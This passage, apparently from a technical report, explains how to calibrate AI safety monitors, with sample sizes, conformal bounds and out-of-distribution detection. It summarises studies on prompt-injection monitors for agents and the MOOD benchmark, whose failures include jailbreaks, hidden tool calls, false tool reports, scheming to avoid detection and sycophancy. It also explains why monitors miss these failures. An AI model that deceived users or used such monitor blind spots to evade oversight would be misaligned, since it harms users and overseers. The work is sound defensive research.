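Engineers often set the threshold so that 5% of their safe calibration cases score above it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this 1,000 times in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, and only about half the thresholds kept the true false positive rate below 5%. They propose a stricter threshold, chosen so that the true rate exceeds 5% with probability at most δ.

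The strictest threshold that m safe cases can supply is the highest of their scores. Let α be the limit on false alarms, and let t be the score that a share α of all safe cases exceed. The threshold ends up below t only if all m calibration cases do. If the cases are independent, this has a probability of (1 − α)^m. Requiring (1 − α)^m ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The inequality changes direction because log(1 − α) is negative. With a 5% limit and 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05 and the right-hand side is 58.4, so the company needs 59 safe cases. A 1% limit requires 299 cases and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. The earlier 5% bound on failing regimes, based on 59 passes, came from the same calculation.

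With 59 safe calibration cases, none can be allowed to score above the threshold. With 100 cases, one can, and with 372 cases, 11 can, or about 3%. More calibration data therefore lets the engineers lower the threshold towards the score that 5% of all safe cases exceed, so the monitor catches more unsafe cases.

Limiting misses requires a separate sample of false reports. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) derives the same minimum sample size for each class separately, so guaranteeing that the monitor misses at most 5% of false reports takes at least 59 independent false reports. At the guessed rate of 2% for short Korean chats, the engineers would have to check about 2,950 live chats to find 59.

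The formula also assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from the conditions of use. Suppose that at some threshold the monitor wrongly flags half the safe chats in one regime out of ten and none elsewhere, for an overall rate of 5%. With one chat from each of 59 randomly drawn regimes, the chance of seeing no false alarm is 0.95^59, or about 5%. With 15 chats from each of four randomly drawn regimes, the chance is about 0.9^4, or 66%, because the sample usually includes no bad regime. Collecting 10,000 chats from those four regimes wouldn't change this. If the company calibrates on 299 chats from one regime, the resulting 1% limit applies only to that regime.

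Steps within one run aren't independent either, so Mahato and Ren call for resampling whole robot episodes when estimating uncertainty.

### False alarms over a long run

False alarms accumulate over a run, as the earlier example with 300 reports showed. If each step of a safe run has an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, for ten steps and 64% for 20. If the steps aren't independent, the chance for ten steps could be as low as 5%, when they always raise alarms together, or as high as 50%, when no two steps ever raise alarms in the same run. The false positive rate per step therefore doesn't determine how many runs somebody has to review.

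The engineers can avoid this problem by calibrating on whole runs. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) reduce each safe sequence to its most suspicious score and set a single threshold so that at most a chosen share of safe sequences ever cross it. Each run then counts as one calibration case, so a 5% limit at 95% confidence requires at least 59 safe runs, however many steps each contains. The method generally kept false alarms within the limit on mathematical solutions and on conversations with people trying to provoke harmful replies. Using scores from the guard model Llama Guard, it caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations.

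Schirmer and colleagues assume that calibration runs and live runs come from the same distribution, but a difference in length can break this assumption. If a company calibrates on ten-step runs and sets the threshold so that 5% of them raise a false alarm, the false alarm rate is about 0.5% per step. If steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a 300-step run at the same threshold is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%.

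### An audit of alarms for AI agents

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, by Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud, addresses sample size and the choice of unit together. The main test runs Qwen2.5-7B as the agent in AgentDojo, an environment in which a tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction. Just after the agent receives the text, a monitor predicts whether the agent will carry out the instruction.

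The agent attempts each case ten times with different random seeds, and Gao counts alarms per case. A case has a false alarm if any of its safe attempts scores above the threshold, and a hit if any of its unsafe attempts does. Of the 82 test cases, 75 had a safe attempt and 38 an unsafe one, so 31 had both and are scored for both false alarms and hits. Gao set the thresholds at 95% confidence on 100 other cases with safe attempts, then used the test set once. The test used user tasks absent from both training and calibration.

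| Monitor | Caught, 5% setting | False alarms, 5% setting | Caught, 10% setting | False alarms, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations averaged over the request | 0 of 38 | 0% | 4 of 38 | 0% |
| Activations at the last token | 2 of 38 | 0% | 20 of 38 | 18.7% |
| Visible text and tool details | 2 of 38 | 2.7% | 22 of 38 | 20.0% |
| Last-token activations and visible text combined | 1 of 38 | 0% | 22 of 38 | 20.0% |

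The first monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts, the highest in the test, but caught nothing at the 5% setting. Its threshold was valid, but too few unsafe attempts scored above the highest safe ones. At the 10% setting, the other three monitors raised nearly twice as many false alarms as the limit allowed. The last-token monitor raised 14 in 75 cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more would have been 0.17%. A change of tasks within one benchmark was probably enough to push false alarms over the limit.

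Gao had required at least 40 cases with an unsafe attempt, and the test had fewer, so the paper labels its support insufficient. The test covers one attack, four groups of tasks and one layer of a small model. At the 5% setting, every hit came from the tasks involving Slack. Treating ten attempts as one unit is a stress test, and it doesn't represent a company whose assistant runs each task once. With one attempt per case and a recalibrated threshold, the text monitor caught 36% at the 5% setting, compared with 5% for ten attempts. Monitors did better on the high-stakes data from McKenzie and colleagues, where a combined monitor caught 64% at the 5% setting, with false alarms on under 1% of the safe inputs.

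### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods set a threshold from calibration scores without assuming any particular shape for their distribution. They do assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to arrive in any order. With n safe calibration cases, a new safe case is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it exceeds the k-th highest calibration score with probability at most k/(n + 1). If n is 99 and the threshold is the highest calibration score, a new safe case has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it.

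This probability is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, and an unlucky set can give a higher rate. The earlier formula limits the chance of this but requires about three times as many cases.

| Limit on false alarms | Safe cases needed, limit met on average | Safe cases needed, limit met with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
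| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Both guarantees can fail under distribution shift. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove that, for independent cases, the error rate rises by at most about twice the total variation distance between calibration and live data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions. If it is 2%, a 5% limit on the error rate becomes 9% at worst. The distance between English and Korean chats is close to 100%, so this bound is as useless as the earlier one on target error. The bound also holds when the distance is measured between the distributions of the monitor's scores alone. That distance could be small if language hardly affects the scores, but checking this requires safe Korean chats.

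Reweighting can help when only the mix of inputs changes. Suppose 90% of the calibration chats are short and 10% are long, while live traffic is half and half. At some threshold, the monitor wrongly flags 1% of safe short chats and 20% of safe long ones. The false alarm rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9% on the calibration data, but 10.5% on live traffic. The method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration score by that kind of input's share of live traffic divided by its share of the calibration data. The weights here are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for short chats and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for long ones. With these weights, the calibration data gives the correct rate of 10.5%, so the threshold has to rise.

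*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the guarantee holds only if every kind of input the monitor meets in use could also have appeared in the calibration data. If the calibration data excludes long chats, for example, no weighting can correct for their absence. *KMM-CP* (2026) adds that the guarantee is exact only when the weights are known, and engineers usually have to estimate them. The guarantee also requires safe chats of each kind to score alike in calibration and in use.

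A threshold sometimes keeps the error rate near its limit after the data shift, even without a guarantee. *CARE* (2026), which describes a safety layer for medical summaries, reports 20 tests in which a threshold set on one dataset was applied to another. The error rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 tests and reached 15.5% in the other. The thresholds had been much stricter than necessary on their original datasets, and this margin offset most of the effect of the shift. The paper still recommends recalibrating for a new domain.

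### One threshold or several

The company can use one threshold for all regimes, a separate one for each, or the strictest one that any regime requires, applied to all of them. In the invented example below, 90% of safe chats are English and 10% are Korean. Scores for safe English chats follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for safe Korean chats are 1 higher, and false reports score 3 higher than safe chats in the same language. Each option is meant to meet a 5% limit.

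| Choice | Threshold | False alarms, English | False alarms, Korean | Caught, English | Caught, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all traffic | 1.84 | 3.3% | 20% | 88% | 98% |
| One per regime | 1.64 and 2.64 | 5% | 5% | 91% | 91% |
| The worst regime's | 2.64 | 0.4% | 5% | 64% | 91% |

A single threshold meets the limit on average, but Korean users get four times the intended rate. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar result for software that outlines organs in scans. With one global threshold, missed tissue exceeded the limit for five or six of 12 organs, and the threshold was stricter than necessary for the easy ones. Setting a separate threshold for each organ worked on the original dataset. On a new dataset, only three organs had a threshold that excluded anything and still kept missed tissue within a 10% limit.

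Separate thresholds also need a lot of data. A 1% limit in each of 60 regimes requires 60 × 299 = 17,940 safe cases. Each threshold still has up to a 5% chance of exceeding its limit, so about three of the 60 might. To be 95% confident in all 60 at once, the company can divide δ by 60, which raises the minimum to 706 cases per regime. Groups with too few examples can't support a strict limit, because the lowest limit that n examples can support, even on average, is 1/(n + 1). *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets separate limits for different kinds of field in an agent's tool calls. For one kind of field, the lowest supportable limit averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model.

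Where false reports are rare, the company can limit false alarms using a random sample of unlabelled live chats. If 2% of Korean chats contain false reports and the monitor flags 5% of all Korean chats, it flags at most 5%/0.98 = 5.1% of the safe ones. The company can't use this sample to measure how many false reports the monitor misses. The software also has to recognise the regime of each chat, which is easy for language or length and harder for the type of task.

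Using the worst regime's threshold avoids that problem, but in the example the monitor then misses more than a quarter of the unsafe English chats it would otherwise catch. The threshold is also reliable only for regimes the company has measured, because safe chats in a new regime may score even higher.

A monitor with too little calibration data shouldn't make automatic decisions. Another of Gao's tests, on web agents, had only 23 safe calibration cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit. The procedure therefore set no threshold, and the paper doesn't count the lack of false alarms as a success. For unattended runs, the company could have staff review the 20 highest-scoring runs each day, or pass every run to a larger model. Reviewing the top 20 keeps the workload constant and uses the ranking without a threshold. The engineers would still need a random sample of runs for calibration,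 because safe runs picked for their high scores would push the threshold too high.

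## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and adding them to the training data

Reviewing the 20 highest-scoring runs each day finds a failure only if the monitor gives it a high score. A monitor trained on short English chats may give an unfamiliar run a low score for no good reason, so the company also needs to know which runs are unfamiliar. An out-of-distribution detector measures how much an input differs from the training data, whatever its label. It needs no examples of failures, so the engineers can build one from the 3,600 accurate chats they already have.

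### Three measures of unfamiliarity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. With n tokens and probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

A chat's perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, and 50 if it gives every token a probability of 1/50. The engineers first fine-tune the model on the training chats, so that similar chats get a low perplexity.

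The ensemble disagreement method compares several monitors, as in the earlier check for shortcuts, but here they differ only in their random starting points. If five monitors score a chat 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, the training data probably didn't determine how to score it.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a chat's activations are from the training average, relative to how much the training data varies in that direction. For two uncorrelated activations,

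distance = √((x₁/s₁)² + (x₂/s₂)²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the differences from the average and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. Suppose the standard deviations are 2 and 0.2. A difference of 2 in the first activation gives a distance of 1, which is ordinary. The same difference in the second gives a distance of 10.

The full formula also accounts for correlations. If two activations both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, they usually rise and fall together. A chat that is 1 above average on both is at a distance of 1.03, but a chat that is 1 above average on one and 1 below on the other is at 4.47, because that combination is rare even though each value is common by itself.

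The engineers can't apply the formula directly to 4,096 activations with only 3,600 chats, because the chats don't vary at all in some directions and the formula would divide by zero. They can instead keep only the directions in which the chats vary most, or add a small constant to every variance.

A classifier's low confidence is a poor substitute for these measures. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 96.3% accurate on familiar data, but a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets. A classifier can also be unsure about a familiar input because the input is ambiguous.

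### A benchmark of unfamiliar failures

Guard models are hard to test on unfamiliar failures because developers train them on very large safety datasets and rarely publish those datasets in full. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own guard models on deliberately restricted data. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). The guard models' training set has 85,164 conversations, whose opening prompts come from a public collection. A language model wrote replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another model judged how harmful they were.

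The test data contains seven kinds of failure that the training set leaves out:

- Jailbreaks: the assistant complies with a harmful request in disguise, such as one written in code.
- False claims about tools: the assistant pretends that a missing tool exists, or that a failed call succeeded.
- Hidden tool calls: the assistant does something harmful with a tool and doesn't mention it.
- Insecure code: the assistant writes code with security holes.
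- Scheming: the assistant's visible reasoning describes a harmful long-term plan and how to avoid detection.
- Extreme sycophancy: the assistant flatters the user instead of telling the truth.
- Controlling: the assistant steers the user into harmful choices.

The first four failures have unfamiliar prompts, while the last three have prompts like those in training but unusual replies. To check for leaks, Feng and colleagues used a judge model to search the training set for each failure's defining property. The judge found matches in between 0.3% and 7.8% of the conversations it checked, but Feng and colleagues attribute most of these to judge errors. The base models' pre-training data probably included many such texts, but without safety labels.

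Feng and colleagues set every threshold so that 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations raised an alarm, which is about 22 conversations. They combined the guard model with a detector by adding their scores:

combined score = guard score + λ × unfamiliarity score

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar failures, without using any unfamiliar data. Suppose λ is 0.05 and the threshold is 2. A chat with a guard score of −1 and a distance of 90 scores −1 + 0.05 × 90 = 3.5, which raises an alarm. With a guard score of −6 and the same distance, it scores −1.5 and raises no alarm. The combined monitor can therefore miss a failure with a very low guard score, even when its distance is large.

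The table shows recall for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B. The ensemble's score is the highest of five guard models' scores.

| Failures | Guard model | Ensemble | Guard and perplexity | Guard and Mahalanobis | Guard and both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
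| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

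The published averages are higher than the results on unfamiliar failures because they include familiar ones. On the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the guard model caught 31.3%, and adding both detectors raised this to 39.2%. The ensemble didn't help, because its five members gave nearly the same scores. Li and colleagues point out that, more generally, ensemble members agree more as the training data grows, even though the unfamiliar inputs are as unfamiliar as before.

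Adding both detectors raised the published average by a similar amount on four of the other five base models, 5.3 to 7.5 points. On Gemma 2 27B, it raised the average by only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings didn't suit that model. The improvement also depends on the threshold. At a 0.5% false positive rate, adding both detectors to the 9B guard model raised the published average by 1.8 points, so a service that needs very few false alarms may gain little.

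Prompting was even less reliable. A model given written rules and asked to rate each conversation's compliance caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, the best result on that set. But it sometimes gave safe conversations very low ratings, which forced a strict threshold, and it caught nothing on the other five base models.

### Why most tool deception got through

One MOOD conversation closely matches what the tool-report monitor is meant to catch. A user asks for a playlist called "Gym Beats", the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. The guard model caught 0.6% of the failures in the set containing this conversation, and no method tested on the 9B model caught more than 2.7%.

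Perplexity misses such cases because it averages over the whole conversation, so a few improbable tokens have little effect on it. Suppose a chat has 500 tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. If ten tokens in a false report each have a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity rises only to 2.3. If the assistant instead flatters the user for 100 tokens with a probability of 1/20 each, it rises to 3.2. In Feng and colleagues' data, flattery made many tokens improbable and tool deception only a few.

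Mahalanobis distance fails for a different reason. When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest Qwen guard model, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, running from safe to unsafe. Many unfamiliar failures lay near the same line. The researchers suggest that a model's representations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in training. If no training label depended on whether a tool call had succeeded, fine-tuning didn't train the guard model to represent successful and failed calls differently.

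Li and colleagues demonstrated the same effect with images. They trained a small network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Training had not required the network to separate dogs from cats, and its activations for the two largely overlapped. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Even when the activations contain the difference, it can be lost among thousands of irrelevant directions. With two activations, a distance of 10 stands out. With 4,096 uncorrelated activations that follow a normal distribution, the squared distance of an ordinary chat averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. A difference of 10 standard deviations in one direction adds only 100 to the squared distance, so the chat looks fairly ordinary. On image networks, Li and colleagues raised the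 AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average by keeping only the most useful directions. But they needed unfamiliar examples to find those directions, and the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

To find out which of the two problems they have, the engineers can collect some chats with silent tool failures and train a simple classifier to tell their activations from those of ordinary chats, as Li and colleagues did with images. If the classifier fails on held-out chats, a detector that uses the same activations will probably fail too, and they should try another layer or input. If it succeeds, the activations contain the needed information and the problem is the distance measure.

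A more accurate model of the training data wouldn't necessarily help either. Suppose one number describes each chat, and it follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for familiar chats and on 2 for chats from a new regime. Values of −2 and 2 are equally improbable under the familiar curve, so a detector that uses only that curve scores them the same. But a value of 2 is about seven times as likely in the new regime as in the familiar one, while a value of −2 is about 1/400 as likely. To score them differently, the detector needs some information about the new regime.

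### The cost in harmless conversations

A detector also flags harmless inputs that are new. Feng and colleagues measured this with 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili, a language almost absent from the training set.

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| Guard and both | 97.8% |
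| Guard and Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili conversations | 7.6% |

Using Mahalanobis distance, the detector would have flagged nearly every conversation with a Swahili speaker. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to its training data cut the share flagged to 7.6%, while average recall on the failures stayed at 44.8%.

A few examples can have such a large effect because they increase the training data's variance in the direction that made them unusual. Suppose Korean chats differ from the company's 3,600 accurate English chats by 20 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is a distance of 100 standard deviations. After the engineers add 20 Korean chats, the standard deviation in that direction rises to about 1.5, and the distance falls to about 13. However large the original difference was, this direction can't contribute more than √(3,600/20) ≈ 13.4 to a typical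 Korean chat's distance.

This remedy has a drawback because the detector doesn't use labels. Once Korean chats are familiar to the detector, it is also less likely to flag Korean chats with false reports, so the company depends on its learned monitor to catch them. MOOD has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so it can't be used to measure how much protection is lost. The guard model's false positive rate of zero in Swahili could mean that it handles the language well or that it rarely flags anything in Swahili.

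### Whether more varied training data helps

The engineers could instead add new kinds of failure to the learned monitor's training data, hoping that it will also get better at detecting kinds they haven't thought of. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding MOOD's test sets to the training data. Some of the sets resemble each other, which makes the result harder to interpret. For example, training on hidden tool calls raised recall on false claims about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%.

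They compared two arrangements to separate the effect of similarity from that of variety. In the "union", six guard models each train on the original data plus one other kind of failure, and a held-out failure counts as caught if any of the six flags it. In "all-but-one", a single guard model trains on all six kinds. All-but-one should do better if learning from variety helps beyond the similarity between pairs. The results for Gemma 2 9B were as follows.

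| Held-out failure | Original training data | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

All-but-one was far better on scheming and hidden tool calls but about equal or worse on most of the rest. Its advantage on scheming appeared with all six base models, but its advantage on hidden tool calls disappeared with the two larger Qwen models. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone.

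The comparison is somewhat unfair to the all-but-one model, because each of the six models in the union has its own 1% false positive rate. Together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the all-but-one model flags 1%. The practical gain is also larger than the paper's conclusion suggests. Average recall on the held-out kind of failure rose from 31.3% with the original data to 51.8% with all-but-one training, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. A company that can label several new kinds of failure should therefore do so. However, recall stayed close to zero on insecure code, which resembles none of the other kinds.

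MOOD varies the kind of failure, whereas the tool-report monitor is meant to detect one fault in many regimes. The experiment supports labelling regimes that resemble the ones the company is worried about. It gives little reason to expect that labelling five regimes will make the monitor reliable in a sixth that has nothing in common with them.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not detect errors perfectly, because a model can be right about inputs that its training data doesn't cover and wrong about inputs that it does. They say engineers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches.

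An image classifier in their paper correctly classifies 93.7% of ordinary test images and 80.4% of moderately brightened ones. Suppose it receives 1,000 of each, and a perfect detector flags every brightened image. The classifier makes 63 errors on the ordinary images and 196 on the brightened ones. The detector catches 196 of the 259 errors, or 76%, but also rejects 804 correct answers. It is also unclear how bright an image should be before it counts as unfamiliar.

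Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors of unfamiliar images in 54 tests, using 27 image sets and two types of network. The most favourable case was images of new classes, which the classifier always gets wrong. Even then, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most tests, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar classes. Results were worse for altered images and deliberate attacks. The monitor that best detected unfamiliar images wasn't always the best at catching errors.

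The objection is strongest against a company that blocks every unfamiliar conversation. It matters less if flagged conversations only go to a person for labelling, because a harmless Korean chat is still useful as training data. The learned monitor is meant to catch mistakes on familiar inputs, which is why Feng and colleagues combine it with a detector. They measured the combination by the failures it caught, as Guérin and colleagues recommend, and it still did better than the guard model alone. But the Swahili result shows that a detector can override many correct verdicts.

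Guérin and colleagues' remedy is to leave misclassified examples out of the data used to define familiar inputs. In their tests, this raised one detector's average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision. The company could similarly leave out accurate chats that its learned monitor wrongly flags.

Others skip unfamiliarity altogether and predict harm directly. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, point out that even a wrong answer can be harmless, as when a car mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but keeps a safe distance. For an aircraft that must stay within 5 metres of a runway's centre line, they define

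safety metric = |distance from the centre line| − 5

which is negative while the aircraft is safe. Their monitor forecasts this number over the next few moments from its recent values, the learned component's outputs, and conditions such as cloud cover. It produces a range of outcomes and raises an alarm based on the pessimistic end. If the likeliest forecast is −1 but the pessimistic one is +0.3, the monitor warns. The method worked well in simulated taxiing and driving. Its forecasts come from training data too, however, so conditions missing from the simulations raise the same difficulty again. It also needs a measurable definition of harm, which the company lacks for most false reports.

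### Checking patterns and assumptions

The activation-pattern monitor described earlier, from *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018), stores the pattern for each training example as a string of ones and zeros, for neurons that are on and off. In use, it counts the positions where a new input's string differs from the nearest stored one, a number called the Hamming distance, and raises a warning if that number exceeds a set limit. With a limit of one, the monitor accepts an input with the string 10110 if the nearest stored string is 10010, which differs in one position. If the nearest is 01010, which differs in three, it raises a warning. In the paper's tests, the monitor flagged a significant portion of the network's mistakes with few false alarms.

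A simpler design, described in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020), stores the lowest and highest value that each neuron reached on the training data and warns if a new value falls outside that range. Ranges can reveal that every activation has become ten times larger, which on–off patterns miss, but they don't detect unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as the earlier pair of correlated activations that moved in opposite directions. Engineers can record several levels per neuron instead of two, but *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that the Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning.

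Another approach is to list the assumptions behind a safety argument and monitor each one. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, proposes this for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. A mathematical proof shows that the vehicle is safe if several conditions hold, including that it responds to commands as modelled and that its estimate of the distance to the pipeline is accurate within a set limit.

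Some assumptions matter only at certain times. While the vehicle detects no obstacle, it matters whether it has overlooked one, but not how accurately it measures distance to obstacles. Leaving out irrelevant assumptions prevents needless alarms. The monitor then has to combine its confidence in the rest. If four assumptions are independent and each holds with 95% probability, the probability that all four hold is 81%. If they tend to fail together, as when murky water spoils several sonar readings at once, it could be as high as 95%. The proposal is a position paper and reports no experiments. Ruchkin and colleagues also accept a version of Guérin and colleagues' point, that a vehicle can violate an assumption and still be safe.

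The tool-report monitor has no proof of reliability, but its engineers can list the conditions its test results depend on: the chat is in English, it has at most 2,000 tokens, every tool appears in the training data, and the assistant still has the full logs. Simple software can check all four. The last check would catch runs in which a summary has replaced the logs after 150,000 tokens, even if their activations look normal. These rules only cover conditions that somebody thought to list, so the company would still want a detector for others.

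### Flag, label, add and retest

Once a detector or rule flags a conversation, the company can label it and use it to extend the monitor's coverage. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020) automated such a cycle for image classifiers. Each network was trained on about half of a dataset's classes, then given a stream of images from all of them. A monitor compared each image's activations with clusters of training examples from the predicted class. When an image was too far from every cluster, the system requested the correct label, up to a fixed budget. After collecting enough examples of a new class (about 300 for handwritten digits), it retrained the network and the monitor. It kept some labelled images out of retraining to check the network's accuracy, and it relaxed the monitor's thresholds if too many warnings were false.

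| Dataset | Label budget | Share of warnings that were correct | Accuracy after the cycle | Accuracy when trained on all classes from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 81% | 97% | 99% |
| Clothing | 3,000 | 74% | 79% | 91% |
| Small photographs | 2,500 | 75% | 54% | 79% |
| Traffic signs | 1,960 | 67% | 87% | 88% |
| Handwritten letters and digits | 11,280 | 81% | 71% | 86% |

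The cycle nearly matched full training on digits and traffic signs but fell well short of it on photographs. The test conditions were also favorable, because about half the images came from new classes at first, someone could always supply the right label immediately, and new classes appeared at a steady rate.

New regimes will be much rarer in the company's traffic. Suppose 1% of chats come from new regimes, and the detector flags 90% of these and 1% of familiar chats. About 48% of the flagged chats then come from new regimes. If 2% of chats in every regime contain a false report, about two of every 100 flagged chats will contain one. The detector therefore finds new regimes fairly efficiently but finds failures slowly, so the engineers may still have to stage failures in the new regimes.

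A workable cycle for the company has five steps:

1. Each week, collect the most unfamiliar conversations, along with a random sample of the rest to find cases the detector misses.
2. Group them by regime, and label each report as false or accurate.
3. Before any training, set aside some conversations from each regime as a test set, keeping those from the same customer or template together.
4. Add the others to the learned monitor's training data, and retrain it.
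5. Test the new monitor on the new regime and on all the old ones, and set its thresholds again.

Some teams might instead use the flagged examples to train a classifier with an extra "unfamiliar" class, but this class works only for inputs that resemble the examples in it. Li and colleagues trained a network to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

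The engineers should add a regime to the detector's training data only after the learned monitor has passed its test in that regime. Twenty harmless Korean chats might be enough to stop the detector from flagging Korean, but it takes at least 59 Korean false reports to show that the monitor misses at most 5% of them. If the company adds the 20 chats first, the detector will stop flagging Korean long before anyone knows whether the monitor works in Korean.

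## Rechecking the monitor when the model or its use changes

A regime where the tool-report monitor has passed its test can become uncovered again even if the monitor doesn't change. If the company moves to a new version of its assistant, the same Korean chat produces different activations, and the monitor's weights may no longer suit them. If the company keeps the assistant but gives it new work, such as supervising other agents, the activations come from situations that nobody has labelled. A guard model uses text instead of activations, so a new assistant affects it only through changes in the text.

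### What an update does to the ranking

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The training set, XSTest, has 450 short prompts, with the same alarming words in both classes. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's instruction-tuned chat version of its base model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation, which means fine-tuning the base model on text from a stronger model. The AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on types of prompt held out of training, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a second benchmark, OR-Bench.

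The activations had changed much more than these figures suggest. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°. To see why this does little harm, suppose that safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal width, with their centres d standard deviations apart. A probe whose direction is at an angle θ to the line between the centres measures a separation of

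d × cos θ

while the clouds look equally wide from every direction. The cosine of 35° is 0.82, so 82% of the separation remains. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A probe trained directly on the distilled Llama model had an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to d = 2.09. Turning it by 35° leaves 2.09 × 0.82 = 1.71, for an AUROC of 0.89. The transferred probe's measured AUROC was 0.897.

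On the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Part of the turn may have been perpendicular to the probe's weights, which would not affect the score. The angle also predicted the change in AUROC poorly, and directions unrelated to safety turned about as far. Engineers should therefore measure the AUROC on the new model instead of inferring it from the angle.

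A probe's direction may change most early in a model's training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions across the training stages of two OLMo models. The base model's direction differed from the later ones by 44° or 34°, while the later ones were within 4° of one another.

### Why the threshold moves anyway

Rotation affects the gap between safe and unsafe scores, but a threshold also depends on where the scores lie. An update can shift all the scores together, as in the earlier example with Korean chats.

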